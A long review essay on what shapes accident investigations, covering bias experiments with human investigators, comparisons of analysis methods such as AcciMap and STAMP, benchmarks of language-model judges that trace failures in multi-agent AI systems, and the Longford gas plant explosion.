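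There is little evidence that the method works. Woltjer and colleagues report that participants appreciated it and the opportunity to reflect on their work, and that LFV's safety managers were interested in the results. But the participants had spent ten hours in workshops with the method's designers, so they were likely to be polite about it. Woltjer and colleagues do not report whether LFV carried out the proposed activities, or whether its later investigations found other causes or led to better recommendations. A proper test would compare investigation reports from before and after the workshops, coded by someone who did not know which were which, and preferably include a similar organisation that had held no workshops.

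### One card worked through: an invented illustration

This example is invented. It returns to the online shop whose AI agent refunded 400 orders. Six engineers there take turns on call and write a short review whenever an agent fails. The heading of their card comes from the published list, but the text below it is made up:

A review often stops as soon as somebody has a change ready to release. Causes that another team would have to fix get one line or no mention.

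In the brainstorm, the engineers complain about night shifts and the model vendor's secrecy. Nobody mentions how reviews end. When the facilitator puts the card on the table, one engineer says she closed the refund review as soon as the test file was out of the live folder.

Two engineers rate this card highest in their homework. The method asks for real examples, and rather than supply them from memory, they reread the last twelve reviews and write down the final cause in each and why the search ended there. None of the reviews got as far as a launch plan. Seven ended at something the team could change by itself, such as a prompt or a filter, three ended because the vendor would not share its records, and two ended at a broken rule that everyone recognised.

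At the second workshop, the group splits the card in two because missing records and convenient cures need different remedies. They want a clause about records in the next vendor contract. To address convenient cures, the engineers decide that closing an alert will no longer close the review. They also add a line to the review form, "We stopped here because", and will send any cause outside the team's control to a named person who can act on it.

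The product manager, the shop's lawyer and one of the directors join the seminar. The product manager objects that launch plans are none of the on-call team's business. The engineers could put this objection under another card from the published list, "Organisationally uncomfortable recommendations".

If the next twelve reviews still ended at prompts and filters, and the new line always read "fix available", the workshops would have changed little besides the form.

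### People who work on AI failures

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* calls the analysis of incidents in AI safety "nascent". The closest interview studies from 2025 are mostly of people who build AI products or look after their data, and for whom investigating failures is at most part of the job.

The largest is *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, whose incident coding drew on interviews of about an hour each with 16 developers who build software on models trained by others. Another 86 practitioners answered a survey. The developers were generally well aware of how AI can fail, but often did too little about it when preparing a project and choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of guidelines and policies, followed by poor documentation and gaps in their own knowledge. An investigator would later run into the same gaps, because a team's reasons for choosing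 a model can't be looked up if the team never wrote them down. The study left out strictly safety-critical fields, where heavier engineering rules already apply. Like the Swedish questionnaire, it relies on people's accounts of their own practice, and developers have some reason to blame missing guidance for what they did not do.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) comes closer to the question of how teams find causes, but it draws on 60-minute interviews with only five practitioners. Their products included banking chatbots and a system for summarising call-centre calls. The researchers asked how teams discover, diagnose and address failures in systems built on language models, and how those failures feed into later improvements. The interviews centred on daily development and testing, so the practitioners were more likely to mention a bad prompt than a rushed release date.

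*My Precious Crash Data* (2025) draws on 2023 interviews with 12 insiders from 12 organisations about handling and sharing safety-critical data from self-driving vehicles. Such insiders control much of what an outside investigator would need after a crash.

These three studies interviewed a total of 33 people about different jobs, using different questions. They can suggest what to ask AI investigators, but they can't show how often time, staffing or an expected refusal cuts an AI investigation short. Ezell and colleagues argue that organisations responsible for analysing incidents lack enough technical expertise in AI. That is plausible, but it is their own assessment, and they did not survey the organisations.

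For *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), researchers staged an accident with a wearable robot that supports the upper body, then questioned the two people who had investigated it. The investigators found it hard to interpret the recorded data from the muscle sensors and the control system. They also had no expert on the device. A real team would normally include one, who could have asked the manufacturer detailed questions.

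Looking back, they also thought they should have read the data log before interviewing witnesses, because they would have known better what to ask. But they saw a risk in starting with the log, since a log is persuasive but incomplete. Teams that investigate AI agents face the same choice. The trace is usually the first evidence they can get, and if they base their explanation on it, they may interview the product manager only to confirm what they already believe, or not at all.

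## Studies in which different people analyse the same accident

Two investigation reports may name different causes because the accidents were different. Researchers can rule this out by giving several people the same accident to analyse. If the answers still differ, the difference may come from the method, the analysts' training or what somebody told them beforehand. These influences usually occur together. For example, a railway board might hire former train drivers, teach them its own method and let them talk to colleagues who already have a theory. To separate the influences, a study has to change one and keep the others the same, and few studies manage this.

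### The dialysis deaths

Svenson, Lekberg and Johansson (1999), in *On perspective, expertise and differences in accident analyses*, studied a hospital accident in which three patients died during dialysis. A court found only the chief nurse guilty and gave her a conditional prison sentence, and the hospital removed her from her job. When the researchers later asked them who was responsible, engineers and psychologists mainly named others.

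This comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effect of purpose. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular person is guilty, and a judge with an engineering degree would have faced the same question. Svenson and colleagues accept that both matter, and add that a conviction can work against safety if the convicted person is too low in the hierarchy to change how the hospital works.

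Analysts with different training also applied the Accident Evolution and Barrier Function (AEB) method, whose chart has one column for human errors and one for technical failures. The engineers tended to find relatively more human errors. If people simply found what their training prepared them for, the engineers should have found mostly technical failures. Perhaps an engineer who knows how a dialysis machine should work notices more easily where staff departed from the instructions, but that is a guess. The result does little to support Cedergren and Petersen, who attributed the narrow findings of three railway boards to their investigators' technical backgrounds.

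The analysts' training or motivation affected the number of acceptable solutions more than it affected the basic reconstruction of the accident. That makes sense if everyone fills in the same chart, since the chart prompts them all for the same kinds of error but leaves them to think of their own remedies. Svenson and colleagues recommend that people with different training analyse accidents together. On this evidence, a mixed team would help most in making recommendations.

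### A worker with a bad record

Although researchers can't randomly assign people to become engineers, they can randomly vary what they tell them. MacLean (2010) did this with a mock accident in a doctoral thesis in psychology, *Investigating Industrial Investigators*. In the accident, a worker fits a tyre to a truck and inflates it. As he reaches to shut off the valve, the tyre explodes and injures a bystander. MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013) covered the same subject in a journal paper, *Investigating Industrial Investigation*.

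Before reading about the explosion, participants were given safety records for the worker and the tyre. Some read that the worker had a history of unsafe behaviour and the tyre's record was neutral, and the rest read the reverse. As a "warm-up", they then wrote an explanation of a different incident that blamed whichever had the bad record. Next they read about the explosion and divided 100 percent of the cause among the worker, the tyre and anything else. After seeing two more pieces of evidence, one pointing mainly to the worker and one mainly to the tyre, they divided it again.

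MacLean tested 153 students, although the group sizes in the thesis add up to only 122. Students who had read about an unsafe worker initially attributed 61 percent of the cause to him and 27 percent to the tyre. Those who had read about an unsafe tyre attributed 36 percent to the worker and 55 percent to the tyre. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after excluding variation explained by other factors, was 0.27.

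The records also influenced the first answers of 39 professional investigators (partial eta squared = 0.17). After the investigators saw the extra evidence, MacLean could no longer detect a difference between the two groups. On average, they then gave the worker 51 percent and the tyre 28 percent. Everyone in the study received the same two items of evidence, but in a real inquiry a first impression can affect what the investigator collects.

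MacLean expected participants to ask for more information about the worker or the tyre, whichever had the bad record. The students did not, and the professionals asked for roughly equal amounts about the worker, the tyre and other factors. So the records changed what people concluded without clearly changing what they wanted to look at, which isn't quite what "what you look for is what you find" predicts. The measure was crude, though, because participants divided their requests among three headings and never had to choose between actual documents.

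MacLean also reports that participants rated both new pieces of evidence as supporting their original theory, and attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as agreeing with what one already believes. But the ratings may not reflect bias, because most participants had put some blame on both the worker and the tyre, so evidence against either one supported part of their theory.

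Several of the eight professionals in a trial run objected that it was too early to name a cause, and participants counted factors such as supervision and training as well as the worker and the tyre. MacLean then rewrote the instructions. The new warm-up told people to imagine that a thorough investigation had already established the fault, and the main task told them to count only direct causes. These changes made the experiment workable, but they also gave every participant the same stop rule, so the results can't show whether a worker's bad record keeps investigators from looking at management.

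### Leaning towards the worker

Professionals in the tyre experiment tended to blame the worker more than the tyre. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, ran a further study using the same accident and combined it with two earlier ones. The tendency to blame the worker, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.97 for professionals and 0.32 for lay people. The professionals were confident in their conclusions and believed they had been objective.

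This counts as an error only if the right answer is an even split, which is what the researchers wrote the summary to support. A professional could cite statistics that attribute most accidents to human error, but these probably come from investigators' own reports, as MacLean's thesis points out, so they may lean the same way. All three studies also used the same accident, involving a worker and a tyre, and another accident could give a different number.

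### How the accident ended and who suggested what

Investigators nearly always know how badly an accident ended. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation, and varied only what happened to the patient, so the staff's actions were the same in every version. The outcome had a small effect on participants' judgements. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated staff responsibility at 2.99 on average when the patient came to little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. They picked punitive recommendations 42 times in the first case and 67 times in the second, out of more than 800 recommendations in each.

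The 41 experts were less affected, but ten of them chose a punitive recommendation when the patient died, compared with six when there was little or no harm.

A colleague's background may matter too. Occupational Health & Safety's *Cognitive Bias in OHS Investigation* (2024) describes an exercise in which 40 professional investigators read about a logging boat that had sunk, killing its operator. They chose between two next steps, one proposed by an officer from public safety, such as policing, and the other by an officer from industry. For half the participants, the researchers swapped which officer made which proposal. The researchers expected investigators to side with officers like themselves, but 26 of the 40 chose the industry officer's proposal, whatever their background.

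If the officers' backgrounds made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8 percent of the time, so the evidence is weak. The two proposals were also equally good, so nobody chose a worse one by trusting the officer who knew the industry. The exercise therefore does not show that anyone would have accepted a worse proposal from that officer.

### Warnings, checklists and fact-checking

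MacLean also tested a remedy by showing some participants a short slide show about tunnel vision, which advised them to consider alternative explanations. It made no difference to the students' first answers. After the extra evidence, trained students who had read about an unsafe worker divided the cause fairly evenly between him and the tyre, as MacLean had hoped. Those who had read about an unsafe tyre overcorrected and blamed the worker more. MacLean's explanation is that they adjusted for the bad record they knew about, but not for a general tendency to blame people, which they had not noticed.

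The professionals did better. With training, they attributed 33 percent of the cause to factors other than the worker and the tyre, compared with 19 percent without it, and the safety records no longer had a detectable effect. But only 16 professionals received the training, and six of them had read about the unsafe worker.

Many companies rely on a form to keep investigators objective. *An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* (2019) tested a common checklist on which investigators mark the substandard actions and conditions that seem to have contributed to the accident. Participants first read a file about an unsafe worker, unsafe equipment or neither, then searched a database of evidence. They recorded their conclusions on either the checklist or an open-ended form. Those with the checklist identified the causes less accurately and blamed the worker more, and the professionals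 among them looked at fewer pieces of evidence. The file influenced participants whichever form they used.

This experiment separates method from prior information more clearly than any of the others. It is also closer than the tyre experiment to the literal meaning of "what you look for is what you find", because the checklist changed how much evidence professionals looked at as well as what participants concluded.

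MacLean and Schael, in *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, tried a different aid, asking professionals and students to separate the opinions in a witness statement from the possible facts, either before or after judging the likely causes. People who did this first mistook fewer opinions for facts than those who did it afterwards, but reached much the same conclusions about causes. Alliance Manchester Business School's *Managing psychological 'blind spots'* describes a larger training programme involving 170 inspectors from three British regulators. The inspectors valued the chance to examine their assumptions, though the researchers suspect that one session may not be enough to change ingrained habits.

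If warnings only partly work, an organisation could try to control what investigators learn and when they learn it. That would be difficult in a factory where everyone knows everyone, and investigators might not want it. In MacLean's survey of professionals, 86 percent thought the best investigator was someone who already knew something about the people, equipment or job involved.

### Three methods and one derailment

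In February 2007 an express train derailed near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger. It had run over a set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another. The bars holding those rails in position had failed one after another, and five days earlier a manager had forgotten to do an inspection that should have revealed the damage.

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment with three methods: the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's version of the Swiss cheese model; AcciMap, Rasmussen's chart of decisions and events arranged by level, from government down to equipment; and STAMP, Leveson's method. Critics of the Swiss cheese model say it oversimplifies accidents, so one might expect it to miss much that the other two find.

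The Australian model, which is based on the Swiss cheese model, didn't miss much. All the analyses covered how Network Rail, the company in charge of the track, managed maintenance and risk. STAMP gave the fullest account of who controlled what and which feedback they received, but it took about twice as long to apply as the Australian model, and its results did not fit in one readable diagram. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still a viable choice.

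The study's design made agreement likely, however. Underwood carried out two of the analyses and Waterson the other, and they discussed any differences until they agreed. Both worked only from the official investigation report. AcciMap has a row for national government, which they left empty because the report contained nothing to put in it. With STAMP, they could not tell whether years of reorganisation at Network Rail had raised the risk. An investigator using either method during the original inquiry might have asked for the missing records. The comparison shows that analysts using three methods can arrange one set of facts in similar ways, but it provides little evidence about which facts a team using each method would collect.

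### Whether users of one method agree

Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, avoided the problem of enforced consensus by comparing four studies of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The two studies that used STAMP shared 65 percent of the causal factors they identified, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38 percent. The overlap between studies that used different methods was as low as 8 percent.

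The figures for a single method show how much analysts differ when they use the same method. The overlap fell much further when the method changed too, so the method probably has its own effect. But there were only two studies per method, so one unusual team could have produced much of the pattern. The methods also describe causes in different terms, so somebody has to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing. In an earlier conference version, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) put the overlaps at 61 and 31 percent. They also found that each study's recommendations reflected its analyst's focus and knowledge, much as the solutions to the dialysis accident had depended on who proposed them.

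The overlap between methods is another measure of agreement, though Filho and colleagues treat it as a measure of validity. Two methods could identify the same causes and both be wrong, or they could identify different causes that were all real.

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared AcciMap with the standard procedure for applying STAMP and with a newer method called AcciNet. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three, though different people agreed significantly more when they used STAMP. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, the same researchers concluded that such methods need further testing before anyone can use them with confidence.

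These results give some support to Leveson's hope that a better accident model would make explanations less subjective. STAMP seems to increase agreement between analysts, but even in the *Sewol* comparison, where it did best, about a third of the factors did not match.

### Which influence has the best support

The evidence is strongest that investigators are influenced by what they hear beforehand. Researchers controlled this information directly, and it affected both professionals and students across different kinds of accident. The size of the effect in a finished inquiry is much less certain. The effect was substantial in the first answers about the tyre, small when only the patient's outcome changed, and undetectable overall in the professionals' final answers.

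The evidence that the method affects what analysts find comes mainly from the checklist experiment, with some support from the *Sewol* comparison. This is good evidence that a form can make an analysis worse. It is still unclear whether a systemic method leads people to better explanations than an older one, partly because there is no agreed list of correct causes to check the answers against.

The evidence for an effect of training is the weakest, although one of the biggest differences in these studies was between groups of people. In the hospital experiment, members of the public rated staff responsibility at 3.67 on average and experts with a clinical background rated it at 2.82, more than three times the gap between ratings for a harmless outcome and a death. But the participants were volunteers who had answered an advert on social media, and people who go into patient safety may already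 have been less inclined to blame individuals. The evidence is weak partly because researchers can't assign participants twenty years of railway experience as easily as they can change a worker's safety record in a scenario.

### How far a written case resembles an inquiry

MacLean modelled the tyre accident on real investigation reports, and the checklist experiment let participants choose which evidence to open. But the written cases were still very different from a real inquiry. The students spent about 50 minutes on the tyre case, for course credit and a chance of winning $100. They couldn't interview witnesses, visit the site or order a laboratory test of the tyre.

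Whoever writes the case also sets the limit on most of the information available to the people analysing it. For Grayrigg, the official investigators had set that limit years before Underwood and Waterson read the report. A real team can keep asking questions, so it has more opportunities to be misled by an early suspicion, for instance by checking the worker's personnel file instead of going to the tyre supplier. It also has more opportunities to abandon the suspicion, because it has weeks to find a fact that contradicts it and colleagues may object. The experiments can't show which of these is more common.

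None of the participants had to satisfy a commissioning body. They could blame the tyre without losing a contract or exposing an employer to a lawsuit, which are risks in official inquiries where the parties have money or reputations at stake.

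## Tests of software that traces failures in AI agents

In the experiments described so far, people did the analysis. Developers of AI agents increasingly give that job to software, usually another language model, because reading traces is slow. The experts who labelled failed runs for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) needed about 31 minutes each for runs that averaged 33 steps. Some agents take hundreds of steps.

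Software is easier to test than people because researchers can give it thousands of failures. To mark its answers, they must first decide the correct answer for each failure, which requires a rule about how far back to trace. These tests therefore have a written stop rule, which accident reports rarely have.

### What the software reads and returns

Most of this research concerns systems in which several agents share a task. One might plan the work, another search the web and a third check the result. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records 220 failed runs in unusual detail. The trace of each run begins with the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and documents describing the system's design. It then records, for every step, which agent acted, the text that agent received, what it produced and any exchange with a tool.

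A language model, which researchers call the judge, reads the trace and identifies the responsible agent and the step where the run went wrong. The three common methods are to read the whole trace at once, to read one step at a time and check after each whether the mistake has happened yet, or to split the trace in half repeatedly, keeping the half that contains the mistake, until one step is left.

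Chen and colleagues tested their judge on traces that still showed everything the agents had done, but much less of why. Removing the text that each agent had received lowered the judge's accuracy in naming the step from 30 to 19 percent. Removing the general information about the system as well lowered it to 17 percent.

### The decisive error and its stop rule

Much of the field started from Who&When, a dataset published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. In each run, human experts marked one agent and one step as the correct answer. They looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

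For a failed run, let D be the set of steps t such that the run would have succeeded if the agent acting at step t had acted correctly. The step to be identified is the earliest in D, and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. This is the but-for test, restricted so that only an agent's step can be a cause and nothing before the earliest such step counts.

In this invented trace, a customer buys three lamps at £40 each from an online shop. One arrives broken, and she asks for a refund for that lamp.

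1. The coordinating agent asks the order agent what the broken lamp cost.
2. The order agent looks up the order and answers £120, the price of all three.
3. The coordinating agent tells the payment agent to refund £120.
4. The checking agent compares £120 with the order total, finds that they match and approves the refund.
5. The payment agent sends £120.

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have saved the run. At step 4, the checking agent could have noticed that the customer had complained about only one lamp. Step 2 is earlier, so the correct answer is "order agent, step 2".

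Other definitions can lead to different answers. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake, they count the run as recoverable until that agent misses it, so their answer would be the checking agent at step 4. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which no agent repaired, which is again step 2. *DCFA* (2026) covers failures in which no single correction would have been enough, and selects the step whose correction would have reduced the failure most. An engineer would probably repair the price lookup if the answer were step 2, but the check if it were step 4.

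Suppose the shop had no rule that a person must approve refunds above £100, and the team had skipped its tests on orders with several items because the directors had moved the release forward. The approval rule would have stopped this payment, and the tests might well have exposed the fault. But neither omission is a step in the trace, so under these definitions neither can be the correct answer, and a judge that blamed the early release would get no marks even if it was right.

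Researchers also narrow the scope of their tests when they choose which failures to include. Zhang and colleagues left out runs that failed because of the surrounding infrastructure, and accepted only a role recorded in the trace as the responsible party. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and dropped 12 in which the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. These choices are reasonable for testing a tool meant to find agents' mistakes, but an engineer with a new failure doesn't know beforehand whether the agent's behaviour caused it.

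Some failures have no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions. Systemic accident models cover such failures, but a test that always requires the software to name one decisive step assumes a sequential model.

### How often the software finds the marked answer

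The best results on Who&When in 2025 were 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Scores have since risen a lot. *FALAT* (2026) introduced a method that follows how each step depends on earlier ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gave the traces to newer commercial models with only a simple prompt, and the best of these models did better than FALAT at naming the exact step.

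| Test | Software | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short runs | *FALAT* | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Who&When, short runs | GPT-5.6 Terra, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long runs | *FALAT* | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Who&When, long runs | Opus 4.8, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 78.6% | 39.3% |
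| 220 fully recorded runs | Judge that could rerun the system, tested by Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, 1,140 runs | Best of six methods, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run changes a score for the long runs by more than three points. The judge that Chen and colleagues tested also had the right answer to the agents' task. Without that answer, its accuracy in identifying the step fell to 27.6 percent.

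The LongRCA runs are closest in length to serious agent work. They averaged 156 steps, and half continued for at least 48 steps after the marked mistake. The 51.1 percent result is less impressive given that always naming the role most often responsible in each type of task would have been right 40.3 percent of the time. All six methods used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they might do better with a stronger one.

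### Whether the marked answers are right

A judge can score low because it is wrong or because the answer key is wrong. When two of the annotators on LongRCA Bench independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time, and in 38.1 percent of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later reviewed the disagreements and settled on one answer, so a judge marked wrong may have chosen the same step as an annotator who was overruled.

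In a study by In and colleagues, three experts independently marked every step that they thought had contributed to a failure in 289 runs, and the study kept their disagreements. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by only one. The experts had different ideas of how a run should have gone. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that started by writing code. Each expert then found the departures from the run they had in mind, much as an accident model leads investigators to particular causes.

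In and colleagues scored language models' rankings of suspect steps against experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, while random guessing scored 0.31 and 0.13. The model did much better than chance, but it was still far from matching the experts on long runs. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that the poor scores on Who&When come from assuming a single correct answer, and that language models are good at tracing failures if they can give several.

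Causing failures deliberately can also produce a reliable answer key. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs up to a certain step, planted an error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the runs that then failed, which gave 12,326 failures with a known faulty step. The errors were planted by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, so the agent made the mistake because it was told to, but the answer key still counts the agent's step as the correct answer.

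Software can find planted errors from cues unrelated to the errors themselves. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without comparing it with others. For one of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it found the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, which could read the whole trace, found it in 58.8 percent. In these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped just after the error. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on the answers, and both scored nearly 100 percent. When they added relevant reasoning to the later steps, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. A company that chose a tool by its original score could therefore have bought one that mostly detected where the written reasoning stopped.

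Natural failures are a better test of how the software will perform in ordinary use than deliberately planted ones. On another benchmark, which contains both kinds, a word-based classifier found 65.7 percent of the planted errors but only 20 percent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 percent of the planted errors and 54.5 percent of the natural ones.

### Rerunning the agent from each step

For most answer keys, experts judge from the text what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured these outcomes in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. For 47 failed runs of a coding agent, they restored the computer to its state after various steps and let the agent continue many times from each, about 331 times per run. For example, if the agent succeeded in 60 percent of attempts from just before a step and 10 percent from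 just after, that step removed most of the run's chance of success.

They compared these measurements with the answers of four language models, including GPT-6 Astra. The models named 162 steps as the first mistake. The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of them (66 percent), and only 7 were the step where it fell most. The two newest models also found a "first mistake" in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human engineer flagged only one in ten successful runs. But at five of the ten steps measured for the engineer's labels, the chance of success did not fall either.

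The mistakes the models named may still have been real. An agent can misread a file, then notice and recover, so that the error does no lasting harm. Some small falls would also go undetected with as few as 16 attempts on each side of a step.

A more basic limit is that the method judges each step against the agent's own usual performance. In the lamp case, suppose the order agent always gives the total instead of the price of one item, and the checking agent never notices. The chance of success would then be zero from the start, and no step would reduce it. Shen and colleagues used only the 21 of 150 tasks on which the agent had succeeded in two to six of eight attempts. On 28 other tasks, it failed all eight times. Those consistent failures are the most likely to come from the agent's training or design, and this method cannot locate their cause.

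### Lists of failure types

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read 150 traces to identify kinds of failure rather than look for one step. They listed 14 types in three groups: poor specification of the system, agents working badly together, and inadequate checking of results. Agreement between annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.88. But the annotators had refined the definitions by comparing their labels, so this shows that people can apply the list consistently once they share its definitions, not that another team reading the same traces would have written the same list. Agreement can be much lower where the boundaries between types are less clear. In *ATBench* (2026), a collection of unsafe agent runs, people agreed on the type of failure 67.3 percent of the time.

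Annotators who work from a list of failure types can record that something was missing. If a system has no checking agent, they can record that nobody verified the result, even though no step in the trace could be marked as the decisive one for that failure. This points to the system's design, which is one level further back than an agent's mistake.

Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure types exclude failures that come from the limits of the underlying model. They also could not include budgets or release dates, because traces contain nothing about them. The types also depend on which systems produced the traces. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that act for different people and keep information from one another. Several of its failure types have no equivalent among the 14, and three of the 14, including loss of the conversation history, do not occur in the systems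 it studied.

Reading more traces helps to find rare types of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find 80.8 percent of the labels, and 2,000 runs were enough to find 99.2 percent. But the list of labels was made from the same runs, so these percentages don't account for causes that leave no mark in any trace. More runs of the shop's agents, for example, would not reveal why the team skipped its tests.

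### Stated reasoning and the inside of the model

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and judges depend on it heavily. With the reasoning included, three commercial models named the correct step in 56 to 59 percent of runs. When Xu and Gao removed only the reasoning from the 311 traces, the models' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. The experiment did not test whether the reasoning was true. An agent's visible reasoning does not always match how it reached its output, so a judge that relies on it heavily could settle on a plausible but wrong explanation.

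Interpretability researchers look for evidence inside the model. Zheng and colleagues applied this approach to the judge. They gave traces from Who&When to seven small open models and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the marked step from the activations. On short runs, Qwen 7B identified the correct step 14.3 percent of the time with the best prompt, while a probe of its activations identified it 47.6 percent of the time. On long runs, the figures were 7.1 and 28.6 percent.

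Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between what models know and what they say. "Know" may be too strong, because a probe trained on marked steps could succeed by learning what such steps usually look like, as the word-based classifier did. Their second experiment is better evidence. They found parts of each model that concentrated on the marked step, used them to adjust the parts that write the answer, and had the model answer again. Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs rose to 30.2 percent, so the model could use at least some of the information.

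In practice, a bigger model is still the better choice. GPT-5.6 Terra's plain answers were more accurate than any of the probes on the short runs, as were Opus 4.8's on the long runs. These experiments also examined the model doing the investigating. To find out why the order agent in the lamp case gave the wrong price, a shop would have to look inside the order agent's model, which it can't do if it rents a commercial one.

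### Whether the answer has to be so narrow

One defence of these definitions is that people can check the answer to a narrow question. Xu and Gao could expose a benchmark's faults only because it gave a single step in each run as the correct answer. A finding such as "management was under pressure" would be much harder to mark right or wrong.

An engineer can also act immediately on a step that the software identifies. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, 2026) reports that feedback from a small tracing model improved existing agent systems by 4.8 to 14.2 percent. An engineer may not need the exact step, since someone who knows roughly where to look can read the steps around it. On LongRCA Bench, though, the best method came within five steps of the marked step in only 37.4 percent of runs.

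Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting failed runs at the point their measurements indicated would raise the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a language model had named would lower it slightly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a complete trace can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation". It advises naming the first upstream failure that the trace can support, which at least makes it explicit that the trace determines where the search stops.

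The defence is also wrong to assume that only steps can be tested. Cemri and colleagues tested two repairs and measured gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percent. The shop could likewise run the lamp case a hundred times with a rule that a person must approve large refunds and a hundred times without it, then count the overpayments. If the rule prevented most of them, the evidence that its absence was a cause would be as strong as the evidence for the order agent's mistake. A benchmark could include missing safeguards among its correct answers on the same basis, though this would take many more runs.

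Nobody can rerun the three months before a rushed release to check whether the deadline led the team to skip its tests. An investigator would need to read the launch plan and interview the people who changed it.

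## Accidents examined by several inquiries

Investigators need authority to read a launch plan or interview the person who wrote it. The experiments with written cases left out this constraint. Major accidents offer a rougher test, because a company, a safety board, a prosecutor and a court may all examine the same events for their own reasons, and readers can compare where each one stopped.

### The explosion at Longford

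On 25 September 1998 a heat exchanger cracked open at Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia. The explosion killed two men and injured eight others, and the state lost its gas supply for two weeks. The state government set up a Royal Commission, its most powerful form of inquiry. In *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, Hopkins arranged the causes that came to light there in levels, from equipment at the bottom to society at the top.

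The trouble began with a faulty valve, which operators had been working around by adjusting a bypass by hand. They set the bypass wrongly, cold liquid spilled into other parts of the plant, and the pumps that circulated warm oil stopped. According to the coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, the heat exchanger, which normally ran at about 100°C, may have cooled to −48°C, making its metal brittle. After about four hours the operators restarted the warm oil, and the sudden heat broke the exchanger. The escaping gas drifted about 170 metres to a heater with an open flame.

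Hopkins traced these errors to decisions by Esso's managers. In 1992 they had moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne to save money, so there was nobody on site to warn the operators against putting warm oil into a frozen vessel. Without engineers to sort out problems in the process, operators got used to running the plant with alarms sounding. *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) cites evidence of 8,500 alarms in one day.

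Esso measured safety by counting injuries that kept people off work, such as those from falls. It therefore gave the faulty valve a low priority, and nobody filed an incident report when ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch, a month before the accident. The company had also put off a HAZOP, a systematic study of what could go wrong, because of the cost. The study would have identified the danger of losing the warm oil.

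The chart continues above Esso to its American parent, Exxon, which encouraged these studies but let each subsidiary decide whether to do them. The state did not require a safety case, in which a company shows a regulator how it has identified and controlled its hazards, although the federal government had recommended one for sites like Longford. Hopkins put market forces, which drove the cost cutting, at the top. He used the but-for test throughout, and he concedes that this means guessing what would have happened otherwise.

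### Which cause each party chose

None of the parties at the Commission acknowledged the whole chart. Hopkins compared their closing submissions and found three principles of selection, which he equates with Rasmussen's stop rules.

| Party | Cause it stressed | Level | Principle of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esso | Operators' errors | Micro | Self-interest |
| Counsel for the workforce | Esso's negligence | Meso | Self-interest |
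| Insurance Council of Australia | Esso's negligence | Meso | Self-interest, which here coincided with legal liability |
| State government and safety regulator | Failures by Esso alone | Meso | Self-interest |
| Counsel assisting the Commission | Organisational failures that managers could correct | Meso | Prevention |
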